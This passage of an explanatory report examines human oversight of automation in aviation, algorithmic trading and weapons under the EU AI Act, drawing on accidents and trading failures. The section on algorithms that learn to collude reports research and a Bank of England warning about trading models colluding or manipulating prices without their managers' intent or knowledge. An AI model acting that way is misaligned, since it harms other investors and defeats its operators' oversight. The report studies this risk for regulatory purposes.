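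The regulation bars autonomous flight in the open category, even though the risk is lowest there. No authority examines these flights in advance, so the pilot is one of the main safeguards. In the next category, "specific", the operator generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Autonomous flights are possible there if the operator has properly allocated the tasks a remote pilot would otherwise perform. Scrutiny before the flight thus partly replaces a person who can step in during it.

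### The study of single-pilot cruise

Manufacturers would like one pilot to be able to fly alone for long periods. In "extended minimum-crew operations", both pilots would be present for take-off and landing, but one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew. EASA commissioned research, much of it done by the Dutch and German aerospace centres, into whether this could be as safe as flying with two active pilots.

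Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) described how two pilots deal with situations such as an engine failure or bad weather ahead, then worked through each situation again with one pilot flying and the other asleep. Their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* draws on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the two scenarios of an experiment run in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In one, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires fell ill and slowly got worse, so the lone pilot had to judge when to call the other one back. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after the call but had to stay out of all actions and decisions for 15 minutes to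 allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking.

Most crews found the 15-minute rule hard to follow, and several pilots called a fixed waiting time unrealistic. A captain who returns to a double hydraulic failure is unlikely to wait before acting. But earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and people are poor judges of their own recovery.

Pilots left alone in the experiment also lost cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's decisions and actions. One made a mistake in choosing an airport for the sick passenger, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this check.

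Incapacitation was another concern. In an older simulator study, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can yet detect everything a colleague would notice. A camera can track drooping eyelids, but sunglasses or changing light may stop it from working. Software that looks for illogical inputs would detect the problem late, because a pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of a cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

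Sudden collapse is rare, but pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes severe tiredness. American data from the 1980s suggest that having a second pilot matters a great deal. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These flights differed from airline flights in other ways too, but the main difference was the lack of a second pilot.

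The second experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that single-pilot cruise is unsafe. Both experiments had few participants. The "resting" pilots in Munich waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and knew that someone would soon call them back, so that experiment could not test how well people work after real sleep. In the A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted single-pilot period as otherwise, but the second pilot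 was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot. EASA therefore limits its conclusion to current cockpit design, and the study provides little evidence about future cockpits built for one pilot. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew better and reduces its workload, and to prove its benefits first on flights with two pilots. It has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

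### What manufacturers and pilots want

Airbus argues that new technology would let crews organise their time better and balance work and rest on long flights. The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* reports that Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the necessary aircraft features. Airlines could also save money, because some now carry a third pilot on long flights so that the others can rest. Fortune (2022) reported that more than 40 countries had asked the UN's aviation body, ICAO, to help make single-pilot flights safe.

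Pilots' organisations reject the idea outright. Ambrosi, de Bruijn and Mansumitchai (2024), the presidents of three of them, wrote that technology alone would never replace two pilots in the cockpit. The international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) argue in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that the concept solves no safety problem and exists to cut labour costs. They add that young pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight. This argument has received less attention than incapacitation, but it may matter more in the long run, since it concerns the same loss of skill that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. The ITF formally joined the pilots' campaign on 6 December 2026, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

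Both sides can use the evidence on tiredness. *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l'alerte des cockpits* (Brémont, 2026) reports a recent survey of nearly 7,200 European pilots, in which almost three-quarters said they had fallen asleep for a moment in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Airbus could argue that pilots evidently need more sleep, which its plan would provide, while pilots could argue that when one of them nods off today, another is usually in the next seat. For now the pilots' argument is stronger, because airlines could give crews more rest without leaving anyone alone at the controls, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can reliably detect a sleeping pilot.

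A US decision also suggests that operators may not follow the conditions attached to single-pilot flying. In September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The change affects about 1,250 aircraft. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) reports that the decision followed widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents. Airlines are easier to supervise than the owners of small jets, so the comparison with an A350 is loose.

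### When the machine has priority

The law requires pilots to follow a machine's instruction over a person's in one situation. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, which communicates with the same system on other aircraft. If it predicts a collision, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. Under Regulation 923/2012, the pilots must follow this instruction at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard it only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

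A collision near Überlingen in southern Germany shows most clearly why this rule exists. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a DHL cargo Boeing carrying two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was handling both planes, covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines.

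The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend and they kept descending. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people died.

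In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS instruction as the immediate causes. But it also found that the international rules and the manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual gave the controller's instructions more weight than TCAS. The BFU also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company for tolerating, over several years, one controller working at night while the other rested. This arrangement clearly resembles single-pilot cruise.

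Pilots have good reason to put TCAS ahead of the controller. The two aircraft's systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, which work best if both crews follow them. If one crew obeys TCAS and the other obeys a controller, both may descend, as they did at Überlingen. The controller there also had less information than TCAS, because the radar picture was several seconds old and did not show the instructions TCAS had given the pilots. With half a minute left, no one had time to work out which instruction was better.

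In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, and ICAO tightened its procedures the following year. TCAS also needed improvement, and a later version is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft does not comply. From December 2015, the EU required that version on airliners already in service.

This rule does not necessarily conflict with Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to disregard a system. Pilots can still fly against a TCAS instruction, but the law forbids this unless safety demands it. Article 14 covers the ability to disregard a system and leaves open when using it is wise. When several people must act consistently within seconds, letting each decide whether to trust the machine can be more dangerous than the machine's occasional mistakes.

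### The 737 MAX and the cut-out switches

Article 14 also mentions a stop button that halts a system in a safe state. Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show why the state a system is left in matters as much as the ability to stop it. The software involved, MCAS, was ordinary automation, not AI. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time.

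On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. After the accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded crews that they could stop unwanted movements of the stabiliser with two cut-out switches, which disconnect its electric motor.

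The same failure hit Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. According to the 2022 final report by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, the pilots used the switches within a few minutes of take-off. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but MCAS had already left it in a position that forced the nose down. The switches also disabled the electric controls that pilots normally use to move it back. The crew tried to turn it by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made this impossible. The electric motor was then reconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

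The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that it was a cause, but argued that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power and used the electric controls too little. Boeing's bulletin had mentioned that pilots could use those controls to ease the forces before operating the switches. The criticism has some merit, but it also means that pilots could stop MCAS safely only after another step, which they had to remember near the ground with several alarms going off.

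The switches had worked on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reports that the previous crew used them when the same fault occurred and landed in Jakarta. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit. Whether the switches led to a safe state therefore depended on the aircraft's speed, the position of the stabiliser and how quickly the crew understood the problem.

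Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates at most once per event, and cannot push the nose down further than pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes make it less important for the crew to reach the switches in time.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected by itself, and some of the automatic protections against a stall, a loss of lift, also switched off. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

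The aircraft was in level flight and still under the pilots' control, and the faulty readings lasted less than a minute. If the crew had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot responded effectively. The warning then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the system treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning sometimes came back.

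The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not work out what was wrong either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in dealing with unreliable airspeed.

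A pilot opposed to single-pilot cruise could fairly point out that the captain came back too late to take in the situation, and Airbus could just as fairly answer that two pilots were already in their seats and did not save the aircraft. The accident is stronger evidence about how well pilots are prepared than about how many are needed, since a third pilot with the same gap in training might not have helped.

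It also complicates the idea of a safe state, because whether a state is safe can depend on whether the crew knows what to do next. This crew did not, so level flight at 35,000 feet was not a safe state for them. A regulator who tested only whether the autopilot would disconnect when its data became unreliable would have found no problem.

### What aviation adds to oversight

In aviation, the institutions around the pilot do much to make oversight effective. The first is certification, in which an authority examines the aircraft, including the assumptions about what its crew can do, before it carries passengers. This failed with the MAX, where KNKT found that the assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction followed industry guidance but were wrong. Certification lets regulators test whether people can use a stop button in time, but only if the tests use realistic crews and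 alarms.

EU rules also generally require airline pilots to pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, where crews can practise emergencies they may never meet in service. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to be competent but sets no such test. Regular checks help only with the situations they cover. The crew of flight 447 faced one that their checks had not covered, and after the accident the BEA recommended training in manual flying at high altitude.

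Incident reporting is meant to reveal problems before they kill anyone. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots and others to report serious safety events within 72 hours, and largely protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. The crew that landed the Lion Air aircraft in Jakarta did not record the full extent of the problem, so neither the engineers nor the next crew knew how serious it was. Before flight 447, other crews had reported losing their airspeed readings to ice, but Air France was only starting to replace the probes. Legal protection does not always persuade people to report problems. According to Brémont, many European pilots are reluctant to report fatigue, especially in France.

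When an accident happens, investigators independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator try to explain it. Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 requires every member state to have such an authority, whose sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, without assigning blame or liability. This lets investigators look beyond the last person who could have intervened. At Überlingen, they also examined the staffing practices and international rules behind one controller's late reaction. Independent investigators can still disagree, as the dispute over flight 302 shows, but the published reports let outsiders compare their arguments.

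The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but it leaves much of the investigation to the providers. It creates no independent body like the BEA or the BFU to find out why an overseer failed to stop a harmful decision.

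## Control of trading algorithms and other financial AI

As with aircraft, the AI Act leaves the automation of financial markets to older rules. The two financial uses that Annex III lists as high-risk both involve decisions about individuals. They are assessing creditworthiness, which includes banks' mortgage scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. If an insurer uses AI to estimate from medical records how likely a customer is to die within 20 years, and bases the premium on that estimate, the oversight duties will apply from December 2027. Systems that price car insurance are not on the list, although a high premium can make driving unaffordable.

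Share trading is not on the list either. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), confirms this in a briefing for national supervisors, but adds that the list comes up for review every year. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* calls that remark somewhat pointed and warns that a high-risk label could harm competition and innovation in EU markets. The label seems unlikely for now. The Commission can add a use on its own only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. A market crash mainly threatens people's savings, so adding trading would probably take new legislation.

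Much trading software would fall outside the Act. A program that sells whenever a price drops by 2% only follows a rule somebody wrote, so it would probably not count as an AI system. But it can do as much damage as a neural network if it sends enough orders. The trading rules therefore cover algorithms of every kind.

### When trading counts as algorithmic

MiFID II, Directive 2014/65/EU, is the EU's main law on investment services. Article 17 requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have effective systems and risk controls. Their trading systems must be resilient, keep within suitable limits, and not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016).

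Trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 200,000 shares. The trading is algorithmic if the broker's software splits the sale into 2,000 small orders and picks the moment for each, but not if the software only identifies the shares as expensive and a trader enters the order by hand.

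Some firms require a trader to authorise orders, and might argue that their trading is therefore not algorithmic. ESMA rejects this because a computer has still determined the orders' parameters. The European Commission reasons in much the same way about high-risk AI, where human approval does not change a system's classification. ESMA's reading gives the words "limited or no human intervention" little effect, and its briefing is not binding, so a firm could still try the argument in court. Few firms would gain much from winning, since ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception and expects firms to have controls against erroneous orders even when people do the trading.

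MiFID II also allocates responsibility more simply than the AI Act, which divides it between provider and deployer. A firm that buys its trading algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend the algorithm at any time without the supplier's consent.

### Before an algorithm trades

A firm must test a new algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working when markets are under stress, and can be switched off if necessary. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange. A person chosen by senior management then authorises its use.

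Even after that, the algorithm may trade only within limits the firm has set in advance. These limits cover the number of securities and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of the algorithm's positions. The broker might let a new version of its selling software trade only the carmaker's shares, on one exchange, for the first week.

These steps apply again after every substantial update. The firm must record who made each change and who approved it.

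Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to have enough staff with the skills to manage their algorithms, and to evaluate those skills regularly. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires overseers to have competence and authority, but it does not require employers to keep evaluating them.

### Limits on each order

Once trading starts, software checks every order before it reaches the exchange. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits block orders of unusual value or volume and cap the number of messages the firm can send. If the carmaker's shares trade at €50, a collar of 5% would stop the broker's software from offering them at €40. A maximum order value of €1 million would stop it from offering all 200,000 shares, worth €10 million, in one order.

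The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. After a set number of executions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Unlike a stop button, this limit halts trading without anyone having to act.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order proceed. Hard blocks are compulsory and soft blocks are strongly recommended. A firm can send an order despite a hard block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. ESMA also expects firms to apply value or volume limits both to the original order and to the smaller orders into which the software splits it, because an excessively large sale could otherwise pass as thousands of ordinary ones.

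The law prescribes the types of limit, but each firm sets the values according to its business and risk appetite. A firm can therefore have every control the regulation requires and still set the limits too high to stop anything.

### Monitoring and the kill function

While an algorithm trades, both the trader in charge of it and an independent risk function must watch for signs of disorderly trading. Their systems have to raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the people watching at any time.

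A firm must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses, an ability known as kill functionality. Compliance staff must either be able to operate it themselves or have constant contact with someone who can.

The kill function cannot undo a completed trade. If an algorithm buys shares and then sells futures to limit the risk, stopping it between the two steps leaves the firm holding the shares without that protection. A firm that supplies much of the buying and selling in a market can also make prices more erratic by withdrawing suddenly. The European Commission's regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to plan how they will manage the remaining positions. This is close to the AI Act's idea of a safe state, but it also involves keeping the market safe, and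 the firm does not control the market.

Once a year, the firm assesses its own algorithms, controls and compliance. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors, if it has any, examine the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies found. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. ESMA wants firms to state, article by article, whether they comply with the regulation. Because the firm assesses itself, it may repeat in the report any misjudgment it made when it set its limits.

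### Controls outside the firm

EU law also requires exchanges to have controls, because a firm's controls cover only its own orders and an exchange receives orders from all its members. Exchanges must limit how many orders each member sends per second and have mechanisms to manage volatility, according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation. They must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for instance at the member's request. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, exchanges have the same five seconds as firms to raise alerts.

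The best-known volatility mechanism is the circuit breaker, which halts trading when a price moves too far too fast. It works without identifying who caused the move, which is useful when no single algorithm is at fault and the problem comes from how several react to each other.

Brokers control access to the exchange. In the United States, some used to let clients send orders under the broker's name without checking them, which was called unfiltered or naked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a rule in November 2010 that ended this practice. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit and capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls. The EU has a similar rule, under which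 a client's orders must pass through limits that the broker sets and the client cannot change.

### Why nobody approves each order

The fastest trading systems respond to a price change in around ten microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs about a quarter of a second, 25,000 times as long, just to press a button when a light comes on, and longer to decide whether an order makes sense.

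The volume of orders is as much an obstacle to human oversight as their speed. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its software, which completed over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. About 370 trades went through in the time a person takes to react. Checking each trade for five seconds would have taken one person almost 700 eight-hour days.

People therefore have to exercise judgement before or after trading. Beforehand, they decide what the algorithm may do and set its limits. Afterwards, they examine what it did and change it. During trading, the limits enforce decisions people have already made, and staff can intervene only against a pattern of trading, such as a growing loss. Even a timely alert may come too late for many orders, since about 7,400 trades can go through in five seconds at Knight's rate.

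Regulators could instead have slowed trading from microseconds to a speed people can follow. They accepted the speed partly because automated trading also brings investors faster execution and some lower costs, as the SEC points out. Much algorithmic trading is not especially fast. The broker's software may take all day to sell the carmaker's shares, and a trader could easily approve the overall plan. The case against human approval is therefore much weaker for the large instruction than for the small orders that carry it out.

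### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a fund manager used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Markets were already nervous, partly because of Greece's finances. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

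This setting created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders bought the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to each other. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders reselling the same contracts to each other pushed the volume up to 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700, even though the number of investors who wanted to buy had not increased.

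The Dow Jones index of large American companies was already down 3.9% at 2:42 pm. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, SEC chair Schapiro (2010) told the Senate. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so the futures' recovery did not depend on anyone finding the algorithm and switching it off.

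The five-second pause was barely long enough for a person to read a screen, but it broke the loop between the algorithms and gave buyers a chance to return. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a US advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke. People might then need time to work out what the news meant.

The pause ended the fall in futures, but the exchange's safeguard did not cover shares. The Dow kept falling after 2:45:28, and some well-known companies' shares briefly traded for a cent. In June the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010)). The US has since replaced it with price bands that move with the market.

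The control missing at the start was a price limit, which is much simpler. Someone had chosen to let the algorithm sell at any price. A limit would have made it slow down or stop as the market fell, and a person could have set one that morning without having to react to anything.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, and it never retested the function.

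The new code reused a signal that had once activated the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending out trades long after those orders were filled. Within 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it had to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

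The SEC found failures at almost every stage. No second technician had checked the installation, and no written procedure required such a check. The firm's software did not compare the orders leaving the servers with those coming in, which would have exposed the fault at once. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop the trading.

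Staff did have warnings. From about 8 am, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff could see the position growing. But their monitoring tool became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. It also raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so they had to know them by heart.

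Knight also had no procedure for deciding what to do next. Its technicians looked for the fault while the servers went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started running there too.

Knight mistakenly looked for the cause before stopping the trading. Pilots learn to keep the aircraft flying before they diagnose a problem, and the equivalent for a broker in Knight's position was probably to disconnect from the market. That would have been embarrassing and annoyed its customers, but it would have cost far less than $460 million. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since it had one for certain strategies of one of its trading groups.

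An EU-style kill function would not have been enough by itself, because most of the damage came from orders that were executed too quickly to be cancelled. The EU's limit on repeated executions would have helped more. With a sensible threshold, it would have switched the system off without anyone having to understand what was wrong.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). Its loss was almost 40 times as large, and by July 2013 the company had merged with another trading firm.

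### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value. The system created a basket of 349 shares worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a single pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft, and the trader overrode them all without having to read them. A second window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

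The table shows how the order shrank.

| Stage | Effect | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system | Stopped $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | Stopped nothing | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | Stopped seven orders | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $26 billion |
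| Trader cancels after 14 minutes | Stopped the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. The rest still coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The London desk lacked the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had since 2013. London had a limit on the order for each stock, but it was $2 billion. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so a typical order was below the limit. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which would have caught an order of that size.

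Neither the pop-up nor the people assigned to monitor the trading stopped the order. The team normally responsible was on leave, and the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts. Another team received only eight of the alerts meant for it because its software filtered out the rest. That team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

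The warnings had failed, but the trader eventually noticed the mistake and had time to correct it because the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the whole day. At Knight's speed, 14 minutes would have been far too long.

The trader dismissed hundreds of correct warnings, whereas the usual worry about oversight is that people trust a machine when it is wrong. The weak point was the human override, which Article 14 of the AI Act treats as a safeguard. The same can happen when a pilot flies against a collision warning. The trader was not solely to blame, because a window that lists 711 warnings and lets the user dismiss them together encourages people to click through without reading, as an AI agent's constant requests for permission do. The two British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total, and the Prudential Regulation Authority noted that it had repeatedly criticised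 the firm's trading controls since 2018.

ESMA and national supervisors responded to the crash with a joint review of firms' limits in 2024, and several points in ESMA's 2026 briefing seem to address the case. ESMA recommends that traders be unable to bypass a hard block, even by splitting the order, and that overriding a soft block take some active effort, such as re-entering the order's details. A trader who had to retype the quantity would have been more likely to notice that it was in the wrong field.

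### What supervisors expect of AI in trading

Neither MiFID II nor Regulation 2017/589 mentions AI. ESMA included a section on it in the briefing because firms now use AI so widely in trading. It fits AI into the existing controls. It wants supervisors to check whether firms consider their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so ESMA reasons that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. CMS points out that this may not be possible with many AI tools. ESMA does not say that a firm must give up a profitable model it cannot explain, though that seems to follow.

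ESMA's warning about gradual change may matter more in practice. A firm must test an algorithm again after any material change, and ESMA suggests that retraining a machine learning component can count as one. But a model that adjusts itself slightly every night may never change enough in one day to trigger a test, even though after a year it could trade quite differently from the version the firm approved. ESMA expects firms to manage this risk but sets no threshold. EASA is stricter in aviation and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. A similar ban in trading would be costly, because a model that cannot adapt to the market soon becomes unprofitable.

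Other supervisors have considered risks that extend beyond a single firm. In a March 2025 report, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers and the interaction between people and AI among the main risks. If many firms bought similar models, those models might all sell at once, a danger that each firm's own tests could miss. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that they might collude or manipulate prices without their managers' intent or knowledge.

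### Algorithms that learn to collude

Collusion normally requires an agreement. Learning algorithms may reach the same result without one.

Suppose two firms' algorithms both detect that a share is worth more than its price, and each learns by trial and error what earns the most. Each earns more if both buy a little at a time, because heavy buying pushes the price up quickly and removes most of the profit. Either could gain briefly by buying more than the other, but if the other then responds by buying heavily for a while, both lose money and the brief gain isn't worth it. After enough repetitions, both may settle on buying little, without anyone telling them to and without exchanging a message.

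In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji produced this behaviour in simulated markets. They found that it can arise from the threat of retaliation or from a shared flaw in learning. An algorithm that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may never try it again, and if all the algorithms learn this way, they all trade timidly. In both cases the algorithms earn more than they would under competition, at other investors' expense, and prices reflect less of what the traders know.

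A simulation with a few traders and a simple learning method does not show that algorithms collude on real exchanges, which have many more participants and constantly changing conditions. Retaliation seems especially fragile there, because an algorithm has to detect from the price alone that a rival has stopped colluding. The shared flaw is harder to dismiss because it requires no sophisticated strategy, only that many firms train their models in similar ways.

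The controls in Regulation 2017/589 are poorly suited to either. Price collars, alerts and circuit breakers respond to disorder, whereas colluding algorithms would trade in an orderly way and in modest amounts. The kill function would work, but nobody would have a reason to use it. Firms must monitor their trading for signs of market manipulation, but each firm sees only its own orders and those of its clients, and a single algorithm that buys cautiously just looks prudent.

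The law on collusion has a similar gap. EU competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, but this may not cover algorithms that collude without communicating. The EU's market abuse rules are more promising, because they also cover trades that keep a price at an artificial level and do not always require proof of intent. But an authority would have to show what the price would have been if the algorithms had competed.

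Exchanges and regulators can look for the pattern more easily than firms can, because they can compare the orders of several traders. A regulator could also ask a firm to run its algorithm against different simulated rivals, including some that trade aggressively, to see whether it stays cautious when caution is no longer profitable. Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to test for unintended behaviour, but it does not specifically require this kind of test.

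## Autonomous weapons: the Act's exemption and the rules that apply instead

Article 2(3) excludes military systems from the AI Act altogether, which puts weapons further outside it than aircraft or trading software. A missile that uses machine learning to find its own target is therefore not subject to the oversight duty in Article 14 or the bans in Article 5. No general treaty bans such weapons either. States rely on the ordinary law of armed conflict and their own policies, and in November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to try to draft something more specific by 2028.

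### What Article 2(3) excludes

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it. It covers a private contractor that uses AI to direct artillery, but not soldiers who use AI to help the police find a burglar. It also covers systems that have not been placed on the EU market, such as an American program whose target analysis goes only to a European army.

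Recital 24 bases the exemption for national security on the EU treaties, which leave that field to the member states alone. For defence, it adds that the EU's defence policy has its own chapter in the treaties and is subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The argument about the EU's powers is hard to dispute. Whether international law is more appropriate depends on what it requires, and it contains no counterpart to Article 14.

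The word "exclusively" matters for systems with several uses. A firm that sells the same image-recognition software to armies and police forces must make it comply with the Act, but the armies' military use of it is exempt. A civilian system is also exempt when an army uses it for military work. A military system comes under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for law enforcement, public security or humanitarian purposes. According to the recital, whoever puts it to the new use must ensure that it complies.

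### A drone lent to a border force

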